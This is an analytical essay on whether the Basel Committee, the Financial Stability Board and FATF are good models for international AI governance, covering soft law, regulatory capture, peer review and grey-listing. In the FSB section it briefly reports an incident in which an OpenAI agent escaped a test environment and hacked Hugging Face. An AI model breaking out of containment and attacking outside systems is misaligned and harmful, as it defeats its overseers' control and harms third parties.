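# Are Basel, the Financial Stability Board and FATF good models for AI governance?

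## What the three financial bodies are, and which parts AI proposals borrow

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are international bodies that write rules and recommendations for the world's financial system. The Basel Committee deals with the safety of banks, the FSB with risks that could spread through the whole system, and FATF with money laundering and the financing of terrorism. None was created by treaty, and none can order a government or a bank to do anything, but much of what they agree on becomes national law. Since 2023, researchers and companies who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to these bodies as possible models, along with treaty-based organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

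### Rules without a treaty

Soft law is the usual name for agreed international rules that are not legally binding and take effect only when each country puts them into its own law. A treaty, by contrast, binds states once they ratify it. In finance, soft law mostly comes from regulator networks, which are standing groups of national regulators who agree common rules without a treaty. The term "regulator network" fits the Basel Committee best, since its members are central banks and bank supervisors. The FSB also includes finance ministries, and FATF's members are whole governments plus two regional organisations, but both bodies make rules in the same way.

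Such a network's standards become law in stages. Christina Parajon Skinner, a legal scholar who wrote the chapter on the financial bodies in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), describes the process in the United States. Officials from a US agency agree a standard with their foreign counterparts. The agency then rewrites it to suit the US financial system, publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make regulations. Only the final rule binds banks. If the agency doesn't finish this process, the other members can criticise it in a published review, but there is no court where they can challenge it.

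### How each body began and what it does

Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, collapsed in 1974 amid wider trouble in the currency and banking markets. In response, the central bank governors of the G10 group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of that year. Skinner counts 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions (countries, plus places such as Hong Kong that run their own financial regulation). The Committee's *Charter* ties admission to how much a country's banking sector matters for global stability, so membership was never meant to be universal. Members decide by consensus and normally meet three times a year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that central banks own, provides the secretariat, whose staff are mostly on loan from the members.

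The Committee sets minimum standards, the best known of which concern capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors are at risk. If one country lets its banks hold only 3 of capital, those banks can lend more cheaply than their foreign rivals, and every other regulator comes under pressure to follow. A common minimum removes some of that pressure. The third Basel accord, which the Committee adopted in 2010 after the global financial crisis, added standards for liquidity (ready cash to meet withdrawals) and stable funding, along with guidance on stress tests. Skinner says most advanced economies have been diligent in carrying out the accords, though in 2024 the United States had still not finished implementing the third.

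The FSB began in April 2009 as a relaunch of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* gives the April date, the month of the London summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies. A press release by the Financial Stability Board (2009) from the Pittsburgh summit that September confirms the date and records the leaders' endorsement of a charter. Skinner instead has the G20 creating the FSB at its Cannes summit in November 2011, but that summit only asked for a sturdier organisation. A revised charter followed in June 2012, and in January 2013 the FSB became a non-profit association under Swiss law. This history is of some use to anyone planning an AI body, because the FSB built on an existing forum and worked for almost four years before it took on a legal form of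 its own.

The FSB monitors the financial system as a whole. Under the 2012 version of its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), it assesses weaknesses in global finance, runs early warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), helps plan for the failure of large cross-border firms and coordinates the bodies that write standards for particular industries, including the Basel Committee. It writes standards itself only where no other body does or where an issue affects several industries, as with its principles for winding down failing financial institutions. As of 2018, its members came from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, and also included the IMF, the World Bank, two other international institutions and six specialist standard-setters. Larger economies get more seats, but decisions require consensus.

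Skinner describes three kinds of FSB output: standards that members expect one another to carry out, looser "roadmaps" such as the current one on cross-border payments, and research papers on emerging risks. She writes that the impact of the papers, which are meant to give early warning, is difficult to judge. Her doubt deserves some weight, because people designing AI governance tend to find early warning the FSB's most attractive feature.

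FATF started as a temporary arrangement. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 because drug traffickers were moving their profits through the banks, and its first mandate would have run out in 1990. Members kept extending the mandate and widened it to cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The current text, FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), has no end date. Criminals still launder between 2 and 5 percent of world output each year, according to a UN estimate cited by Skinner.

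By 2024 FATF had 40 members, the newest being Indonesia, according to the trade publication WTTL. It had suspended Russia in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, the first suspension in its history according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. Interfax (2025) reported in October 2025 that Russia's status had not changed. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards and reviews as FATF, so the full network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

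FATF's main products are its Recommendations, which set out the laws and institutions a country needs against illicit finance, and its mutual evaluations. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries check a country's laws, then visit and ask for evidence that the laws work. FATF publishes the result, and a country with serious gaps can be put on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list.

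### No legal force, and a promise all the same

Each body's founding text contains both a legal disclaimer and a commitment. Under section 3 of its charter, the Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". The FSB and FATF have almost identical disclaimers, which state that their texts are "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

The commitments are more demanding than those disclaimers might suggest. Basel members agree to put the standards into domestic rules by the Committee's deadline and to let other members review the outcome. They may adopt stricter rules than the standard requires. If a country cannot copy the text literally into its law, it should look for the closest equivalent. FSB members commit to implementing international financial standards and to undergoing periodic peer review. FATF members promise to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations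 and to undergo evaluations that FATF will publish.

FATF's members can approve a non-binding declaration faster than a treaty. In April 2026 FATF's ministers were about to issue a joint declaration, and the European Commission, which is a member, needed permission from the EU's governments to sign it. According to the Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026), the governments began a written procedure to approve "a non-binding instrument" on 7 April and finished it on the morning of 9 April. However, the declaration mostly set priorities, with fraud near the top, and two days would not have been enough to agree a new standard.

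The promises in the charters cannot be the only reason the rules spread, because countries that never made them follow the rules too. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a scholarly chapter, describes wide adoption of Basel standards in the laws of non-member countries. An AI body that copied only the charters would miss the other reasons countries adopt the rules, which matter more.

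### What the networks are for, and where they fall short

Skinner gives four purposes for these bodies. The first is to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which risky or unlawful business moves from strict countries to lax ones. The second is to close gaps in information, since a supervisor who sees only the domestic part of a global bank can miss risks in the rest of it. The third is to build working relations, so that officials who must deal with each other in a crisis have already met. The fourth is to apply peer pressure by having members review one another and name those who fall behind.

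Arbitrage and information gaps arise in AI much as they do in finance. A developer can serve users in a country where it has no office, and a person in one country can misuse a model built in a second to do harm in a third. Working relations are easy to start and probably worth having under any design. Peer pressure may not work as well, because it depends on governments caring what the reviewers think. Even within finance, Skinner reports, FATF has had more trouble than Basel in getting countries to comply, partly because money laundering happens in many more places than large international banks operate in, and those places differ in their ability and willingness to comply. FATF responded by letting countries concentrate their effort where their own risks are highest. An AI body would find it easier to get countries to comply if it dealt only with the few that build frontier AI (the most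 capable general-purpose models of the day) than if it tried to stop misuse everywhere.

Skinner thinks the system has coordinated principles and ideas fairly well, and that soft law is quicker and more adaptable than a formal institution. But the bodies' work ends up in law even though no legislature authorised them and the officials who write the standards are not elected. Skinner expects questions about legitimacy to grow as the standards become stricter. She also objects to how hard it is for outsiders to learn who sits in the working groups, because she thinks this secrecy makes it easy for special interests to capture the groups, so that the rules serve the industry they should restrain.

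The charge of secrecy applies only partly to Basel. The Committee must seek public comment on its draft standards, normally for 90 days, and it usually publishes the replies. It also publishes a list of its working groups. But readers still can't learn from this material which individuals wrote a given paragraph or whom they had been talking to, so her complaint holds on that point.

### Where AI proposals place the financial bodies

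The best-known use of FATF as a model comes from eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketch four possible institutions:

- a commission to build scientific consensus on AI's risks and opportunities
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards, help countries carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance
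- a partnership to spread access to advanced AI
- a joint project for research on AI safety

The paper presents FATF as a precedent for the Governance Organization, along with the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It does not discuss Basel or the FSB.

Ho and colleagues use FATF as a model for moderately intrusive oversight. At the least intrusive end of their scale, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At the most intrusive end, international inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, a role partly analogous to the IAEA's. FATF and ICAO fall in between. They check whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. An AI body of this kind would supervise national regulators, which would in turn supervise companies.

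They write that many states, including some that are not full members, adopt FATF standards because they see them as in their own interest. This claim is weaker than it looks, because its source is a memorandum that FATF's own secretariat submitted to the UK Parliament in 2008, and a secretariat has an incentive to describe its rules as popular. The obvious rival explanation is that countries want to stay off FATF's list. States can have both motives, but which one matters more affects how an AI body should be designed. Good standards and some technical help might be enough for AI if states adopt FATF's standards mainly because they see them as beneficial, but not if they do so mainly because they fear being listed.

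*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos written in about 2023, sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilization and emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits or access. FATF is a common example under coordination of policy, which also includes a proposal by Trager and colleagues to certify whole countries' oversight of AI. The IMF and the World Bank appear there too because they shape national policy through conditions on their loans, though few AI writers have explored them as precedents. The FSB appears under stabilization and emergency response, along with a proposal for a "Geotechnology Stability Board". The review does not list Basel as an example of any model.

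That last absence is odd, given that Basel has the better record of getting its members to comply. The FSB's classification is also debatable. Its charter includes coordinating other standard-setters and reviewing how members carry out their commitments, so it would fit equally well under policy coordination, and a designer who treats it only as an emergency model will miss those functions. Maas and Villalobos worry that an emergency response may come too late if it begins after a dangerous system is already in use. They also say that they often describe models without judging how well they work, so a body's inclusion in the review is not evidence that it succeeded.

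Microsoft, which commissioned Skinner's chapter and would be subject to any rules that followed, draws a different lesson from the same institutions. In its own opening chapter, it argues that choosing the most suitable institution matters less than deciding which functions AI needs. It names four functions. One is monitoring and managing globally significant risks, where it sees a parallel with the FSB. Another is setting common standards and helping countries apply them, for which it cites FATF, the FSB, ICAO and the IAEA.

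Picking functions is a sensible way to start, but the functions do not always come apart cleanly. FATF's reviews get attention in finance ministries partly because a listing can follow, and a review without that prospect would be a milder instrument. With that caution, these are the parts on offer:

| Body | What it produces in finance | What an AI designer could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Minimum standards for banks, above all on capital | Common minimum rules that each country may exceed |
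| FSB | Assessments of system-wide weaknesses; coordination of other standard-setters | Early warning, and a place to coordinate separate rule-makers |
| FATF | Recommendations on illicit finance; published evaluations of countries | Country reviews of both law and practice, with consequences for falling short |

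## Writing rules quickly without letting industry decide them

People who recommend a regulator network for AI often cite speed as a reason. Two recent examples from the financial bodies give mixed evidence for this. In 2026 the FSB took about four months to turn a draft on the use of AI in finance into final guidance. The Basel Committee agreed the last part of its third accord in December 2017, but the United States had still not made it law at the start of December 2026.

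### Four months and nine years

The FSB published its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October. The draft offers banks, insurers and other financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, such as who on the board is responsible for it. The other eight cover the life cycle of a single AI system, from the first risk assessment to testing, human supervision and dependence on outside suppliers. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) quotes an official saying that members had worked "on an accelerated timeframe" to keep up with the technology.

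In response to the consultation, the FSB tightened its advice on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and told firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) mentions that an incident in July had worried policymakers in the meantime, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Treaty negotiators could hardly have revised a text in that time.

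However, the FSB was fast mostly because it left out the hard stages. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary, so no country has to put them into law. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not write them to deal with the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help a bank respond to those risks. The FSB also had a head start, since it first studied AI's effect on financial stability in 2017 and updated that study in 2024.

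Agreement probably came easily because the practices contain little that is new. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) describe the draft as a summary of what leading institutions already do. They still expect it to influence supervisors, who could start asking every bank why it doesn't follow the same practices. If that happens, the voluntary guidance will have gained some force without a vote.

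The Basel rules had to pass through every stage. According to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), members were due to have the last part of the third accord in force by January 2023. The review gives the position in October 2025:

- The European Union had finished its rules but postponed the ones on market risk, which is the risk of losses on assets that banks trade.
- The United Kingdom planned to start at the beginning of 2027, and had also delayed its market-risk rules.
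- The United States had published a draft in 2023 that failed to win public acceptance, and had announced no new timetable.

In March 2026 three US agencies withdrew the 2023 draft and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposals had no deadline for banks to comply, which *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) said would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. In June banking and housing groups asked for the rules to start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

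Bowman also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the AI practices, according to the address on a comment letter from the GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets. Because the same official had a leading part in both the quick project and the slow one, the difference in speed is better explained by what each required of banks. Capital rules cost banks money and change who can compete with whom, while a menu of good practices does neither.

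The FSB review projects that nearly 20 years will pass between the start of the third accord and its full implementation, a delay it calls "a lack of agility in the system". Countries implemented the reforms agreed soon after the crisis more fully than later ones, perhaps because the crisis was still fresh in memory. A follow-up review by the FSB looks at whether it designs its policies in a way that helps countries implement them. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists this review among the FSB's reports to the G20 in October 2026.

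Networks can give advice quickly, but they can agree on binding minimum rules quickly only just after a disaster. An AI body could therefore put whatever changes often, such as methods for testing models, into guidance it can revise within months, and keep the minimum rules that countries must legislate very short. The danger is that it will finish the guidance without finishing the minimum rules.

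### Plans for an AI stability board

The best-known plan to copy the FSB relies on speed and gives companies a much larger role. In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the developer Inflection AI, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board". *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) also proposes a scientific panel and an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China.

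They call the aim "technoprudential", after the macroprudential work of bodies like the FSB. Macroprudential regulators look for dangers to the financial system as a whole, which can build up even when each bank seems sound. A technoprudential body would look for ways AI could disrupt relations between states or destabilize societies, and try to act early without stopping useful innovation. It would pool expertise, help prevent or respond to crises, and coordinate national regulators.

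Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) adds that macroprudential governance stays largely outside normal politics because everyone recognises it as too important, and that AI governance could do the same. Basel's experience makes this hard to believe. In its 2025 review, the FSB thought the new US administration was highly likely to change the 2023 draft rule on bank capital, so even a technical rule depended on who had won an election.

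Bremmer and Suleyman compare the largest technology companies with systemically important banks. The FSB uses that term for institutions so large, complex and connected that their disorderly failure would disrupt the wider economy. Since 2011 it has worked with the Basel Committee to name 29 or 30 such banks each year, and those banks must be able to absorb larger losses than other banks. By analogy, the new board would have a "single, direct line" to the biggest AI companies, so that they couldn't use their country of registration to avoid scrutiny.

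If thousands of banks depend on one AI supplier and it goes down, the damage spreads much as it does when a large bank fails, and the FSB's practices on outside suppliers address that risk. But the comparison is also misleading, because a bank threatens the system mainly by failing, while an AI company could cause great harm when it is profitable and its product works exactly as a criminal customer wants. Extra capital and a plan for orderly bankruptcy would do nothing to prevent that harm.

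The board's most ambitious power would cover open models, which anyone can download and run. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous one, Bremmer and Suleyman want the board to have clear authority to take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has no comparable power, since it can name a bank as systemically important but a national regulator has to impose the extra requirements. A board with takedown powers would need a legal basis that the FSB doesn't have, either in a treaty or in the laws of each country where the model might be stored. The board would also have to act before people copied the model. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that governments can do little to stop models spreading once developers have trained them, and note that Meta's first Llama model leaked within days of its release.

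Maas and Villalobos's worry that an emergency response may come too late applies especially here. The board would be most useful against open models if it saw them before release, which would require access to the developers' unreleased work.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), stays closer to the FSB's legal form. It proposes a forum under the G20 with no treaty and no binding rules, because US ratification of a treaty looked unlikely. National regulators would carry out the forum's standards and review one another. SCSP credits Robert Fay, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, with leading the way in adapting the FSB to digital matters. Fay's 2019 "Digital Stability Board" was meant for online platforms and data generally, before chatbots had made AI the main concern.

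Unlike the FSB, which has no company members and decides by consensus, SCSP's proposed forum would make AI companies full voting members once they pass a threshold of computing power. States together would hold twice as many votes as the companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote.

SCSP intends this weighting to keep governments dominant, but a government that sided with its own companies could start with almost half of all votes. Companies would hold one third of the total. If one country hosted half of them, its government would hold close to half of the states' votes, or nearly a third of the total. Its companies would hold another sixth if all companies had equal votes. The government would also gain influence with each additional domestic company that passed the threshold, giving it a reason to promote the companies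 it is supposed to restrain.

### When banks measured their own risk

Regulatory capture can happen even when companies have no vote. The standard example from Basel is the 2004 Basel II accord, which let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

Under the first accord, of 1988, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and held capital equal to 8 percent of the result. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital. Basel II kept the 8 percent but allowed large banks, with their supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The more advanced banks also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula written by the Committee converted these estimates into a risk weight. If a bank's estimates produced a weight of 20 percent, a $100 loan needed only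 $1.60 of capital ($100 × 20% × 8%), and $8 could support $500 of such loans instead of $100.

There was a reasonable case for this. Under fixed weights, a loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a struggling one count as equally risky, which encourages banks to make the riskier loan and charge more for it. The banks had the data and statisticians to tell such loans apart, but they also had an obvious interest in concluding that their loans were safe.

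The last part of Basel III limits the damage with an "output floor". Whatever its own models produce, a bank must count its total risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If a bank held only loans like the one above, with a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor would raise its required capital from $1.60 to $5.80 per $100. The United States and the United Kingdom had not put this package into force by the start of December 2026, twenty-two years after the Committee gave banks the concession.

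The most important similarity between AI developers' safety tests and the banks' models is that the company designing and running them gains from a reassuring result. Under a policy the developer wrote, the results of its tests for dangerous abilities determine which safeguards a model needs before release.

In some ways Basel II was stricter than this. The Committee wrote the formula, a supervisor had to approve each bank's model, and the results were in a common unit, so outsiders could compare banks. Banks could also check their predictions against years of actual defaults. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's estimate against. However, an outside tester with enough access can rerun the same test on an AI model, and AI safety institutes already do some work of this kind.

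A company's tests of its own product are most trustworthy when the company itself would bear the loss from a failure. Freas and colleagues summarise a case from the FSB's draft in which a large bank built a machine-learning model for trading, then postponed it because tests showed that it did not consistently beat the old model and was harder to evaluate. The bank was protecting its own money. An AI developer may lose little by comparison if its model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so its tests for that risk deserve less trust.

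### How much influence the banks had

Scholars disagree about how far the banks were responsible for Basel II. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks captured the process by getting involved first. His case study followed the accord's rules through the negotiations and asked who had access at each stage. The banks' main lobby, the Institute of International Finance, had access to the Basel Committee while it was still choosing its approach. Smaller banks and those from emerging markets came later, when the main choices were hard to reopen. Lall concluded that the large banks gained at the expense of these competitors and of financial stability, and he expected Basel III to turn out the same way.

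In *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, published the same year, Kevin Young used interviews and documents to compare what lobbyists asked of the Committee with what it did. He agreed that the banks had plenty of access, but found that it often did not give them influence. The Committee accepted some demands and refused others. The history of the models partly fits his account. Many large banks wanted to set capital using full models of their entire loan portfolios, but the Committee let them estimate only certain inputs to a formula that it set itself.

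Lall can show that the banks got involved early and that the outcome suited them, but regulators may have believed in risk models for their own reasons, and a study of one accord can't easily separate the two explanations. Comparing demands with results can understate a lobby's influence, because a lobby that wins the principle and loses ten details may look weak if every demand counts the same. I find Lall more persuasive on the choice to use banks' models at all, and Young on what happened after that. Anyone designing an AI body has most reason to guard against industry influence over early choices like that one.

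Both studies look mainly at the Committee, but banks get another chance to influence the rules when each country writes its own law. The US proposal of March 2026 would lower banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, while the earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent, according to CFi.CN's Chinese-language report *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). The report calls the change a major victory for the banks. An AI body could fully protect its drafting from industry influence and still see its standard weakened in the country that hosts most of the developers.

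The FSB (2026) published the names of more than 120 respondents to its consultation on AI. Most are financial firms, trade associations such as the Institute of International Finance, technology vendors and consultancies. Seventeen are individuals. Very few are groups that campaign for the public interest in finance, such as Finance Watch and Better Markets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are not on the list, although respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their replies.

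Despite this lopsided list, the final version was stricter than the draft, at least on agents. This supports Young's argument. But the FSB had also taken input from financial institutions and their technology vendors before it published the draft, and Lall's argument is about that earlier stage. The public can read the replies to a draft much more easily than it can reconstruct the conversations that preceded it.

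### Countries without a seat

Poorer countries had even less say in Basel II than small banks did. When the Committee adopted it, its members were supervisors from 13 rich countries. Brazil, China, India and others joined only in 2009, after the financial crisis had started in the countries that wrote the rules. Most countries still have no seat, though many adopt the standards.

The FSB's regional groups are meant to interact with non-members about FSB initiatives and promote implementation in each region, according to its 2025 review. That sounds more like explaining decisions than letting non-members help make them. Anyone can respond to the FSB's written consultations. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial policymakers mostly from developing countries, commented on the draft in the AI consultation but had no vote on the result.

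SCSP's forum would repeat the pattern. It would admit the G20 members and any other state with a large enough AI company (SCSP's example is the United Arab Emirates). Other countries would have no vote, even if their people use AI every day. Bremmer and Suleyman want their institutions to include all the major players. They acknowledge that most countries lack the money and skills to compete in AI and will depend on a few rich states and companies for access.

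The practical argument for a small membership is that the countries that host AI developers are the ones whose laws can restrain them, and ten countries can agree more easily than 190. This argument is stronger for rules on how companies build models than for rules on how people use them. A bank supervisor in a country with no AI industry may know more about local fraud with cloned voices than any of the members drafting the rules. Leaving that supervisor out speeds up drafting but may cause delays later, when the rules turn out not to suit conditions in such countries.

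### Safeguards, and the expertise they need

The AI proposals contain some protections against capture. Bremmer and Suleyman would involve companies in rule-making from the start and let them sign agreements, but governments would keep a final veto. SCSP would have governments pay most of the forum's costs, and would add advisory committees of academics and civil society groups to balance the companies. These measures would help, but a veto is only useful if governments can tell when a draft is bad, and advisers without votes are easy to ignore.

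The history of Basel suggests two more ways to limit industry's influence. The first follows from Lall's findings. Before releasing a first draft, a rule-making body could publish whom its officials met and what those people asked for. That would also answer part of Skinner's complaint about secret working groups. The second is an equivalent of Basel's output floor. Developers could use their own test results to justify lighter safeguards, but a fixed minimum, such as protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents, would apply however good the results looked.

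All of this takes time. The FSB allowed six weeks for comments on its AI practices, less than half the Basel Committee's usual 90 days, and groups with small staffs are the most likely to miss a short deadline.

Regulators will find expertise harder to get than time. Bremmer and Suleyman write that AI companies alone understand most of what they are creating, and that regulators will need direct access to the technology and the right people to use it. Freas and colleagues report that banks in the FSB's case studies complain that they can't see enough of their AI suppliers' training data or model details, though the banks remain legally accountable for what the systems do. If a bank with a large contract can't get this information, a small international secretariat without legal powers is unlikely to get it by asking.

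Rule-writers would be ignorant without the companies' help, but that help comes from people who know which answer suits their employer. Governments can reduce their dependence on the companies by hiring their own specialists and running their own tests. They would have to offer salaries that compete with the developers' and pay them for years before the first rule is due.

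## Getting countries to comply through reviews, lists and market access

The Basel Committee and the FSB rely on embarrassment to make members follow the rules they have agreed to. FATF's public list adds pressure from banks and investors, and that pressure is the main reason people want a FATF for AI.

### Reviews without a penalty

The Basel Committee sends supervisors from other members to compare a country's rules with the agreed text. They grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014 the Committee published a "materially non-compliant" grade for the European Union, partly because EU law let banks hold less capital than Basel required for loans to small businesses. EU law also exempted many derivatives deals with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept both exceptions, and in 2019 it extended the small-business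 discount to larger loans.

Other assessments went better, and several governments corrected their rules before the assessors had finished. Publishing grades seems to be a good way to get small errors fixed, but this grade did not change the policy of a group of governments that had chosen to favour small businesses for their own political reasons.

FSB reviews are gentler. In some, a team from other members examines one country, usually to check how it responded to earlier IMF and World Bank advice. Others compare all members on a single topic. The FSB then publishes recommendations without an overall grade. A similar review for AI would help governments that wanted to improve, but others could ignore it.

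### Monaco's 28 months on the grey list

Monaco, which left the grey list in October 2026, illustrates how FATF's procedure works. It isn't a FATF member, so Moneyval, the regional body for much of Europe, evaluated it and approved the report in December 2022. Assessors rate a country's laws and institutions against each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

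FATF's International Co-operation Review Group reviews countries that get enough poor marks. In the round of evaluations that covered Monaco, low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes were one of the triggers for this review. The country then has a year to improve. Monaco did not improve enough, and FATF added it to the grey list in June 2024. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has committed to fix its weaknesses within agreed deadlines. Monaco's action plan included making more requests for other countries to seize criminal assets, and imposing stronger penalties on firms that broke the rules.

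By mid-October 2026 FATF had found Monaco's plan substantially complete (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). FATF normally sends a team to confirm that the reforms are real before it removes a country from the list. It removed Monaco on 30 October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). The current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, keeps these steps and adds a roadmap of key actions that a country must finish within three years.

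FATF's grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), named 22 countries and territories in June. In October, FATF removed four and added none, leaving 18, according to a US Treasury notice carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The black list has three countries. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar. A listing doesn't always produce quick reform. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported that FATF had warned Vietnam about its slow progress more than three years after listing it.

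### Why banks and investors react

The grey list carries no formal penalty, and FATF doesn't ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries. But national regulators pass the list on with advice. *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), a notice from the Bahamian securities regulator, encouraged firms to include the listed countries' risks in their assessments. A bank that receives such a notice can guess what its supervisor will ask about at the next inspection. It can examine every payment from a listed country more closely, which takes staff time, or it can drop the customers. If the country is a small market, dropping them is often cheaper.

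Some of this pressure comes from banks' legal duties. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* says the Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself. Its list largely follows FATF's, and EU law requires banks to apply stricter checks to the countries on it. Banks therefore act partly on their own judgement and partly because the EU, which has a large market, has attached rules to a list like FATF's.

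The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that countries on FATF's list were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF wanted. She argues that listing works when investors trust the listing body's judgement and the listed countries compete for foreign money. Her results suggest that fear of the list explains more of the spread of FATF's standards than Ho and colleagues allowed when they wrote that states see the standards as in their own interest.

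In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies and used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

The drop might not last that long. The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* applied the study to Malta. Its €250 million estimate is about 7.6 percent of Malta's quarterly GDP at the time. On the same basis, the $100 billion economy would lose $1.9 billion in capital inflows in a quarter.

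Other researchers have found smaller effects:

- *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For the $100 billion economy, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. The study warns that firms may react during the evaluation, which would hide part of the effect.
- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in a study of payment messages between banks, found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer.
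- Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) found no substantial and consistent effect on banking in the havens that international bodies had blacklisted.

Kudrle studied earlier lists and places that customers often chose for their secrecy, so his result may not apply well to an ordinary economy today. Together, the studies suggest that a listing does reduce the money coming in, but probably by less than the IMF figure, so advocates of an AI list shouldn't use 7.6 percent as their forecast.

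### Effective laws, poor countries and powerful ones

Countries under pressure pass laws faster than they make them work. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012. About half of the assessed countries had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent met the standard for effectiveness. A parliament can pass an ownership law in a few months, while building a register and training investigators to use it takes years. A country that wanted an AI certificate could similarly copy another country's law on model testing without employing anyone who can test a model.

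Even full compliance might achieve less than it seems to. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which records a meeting of about 170 officials, bankers, campaigners and academics, notes that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Authorities confiscate little by comparison, and nobody has measured how much crime the system prevents.

Poor countries bear much of the harm from listing. June's grey list included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, where a bank's withdrawal can cut off aid and remittances. According to the Bahamian notice, FATF had also deferred its reporting on Haiti and Syria. Its older statements on both countries therefore remained in effect, although they might no longer be accurate. FATF has accepted part of the criticism. Since October 2024 it has given the least developed countries low priority for listing unless they pose a significant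 risk, and it can allow them two years to improve first.

None of the 22 places on June's list is among the member countries on FATF's website (FATF 2026). FATF has listed members before, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, but never the United States or China. The latest evaluation of the United States helps explain why.

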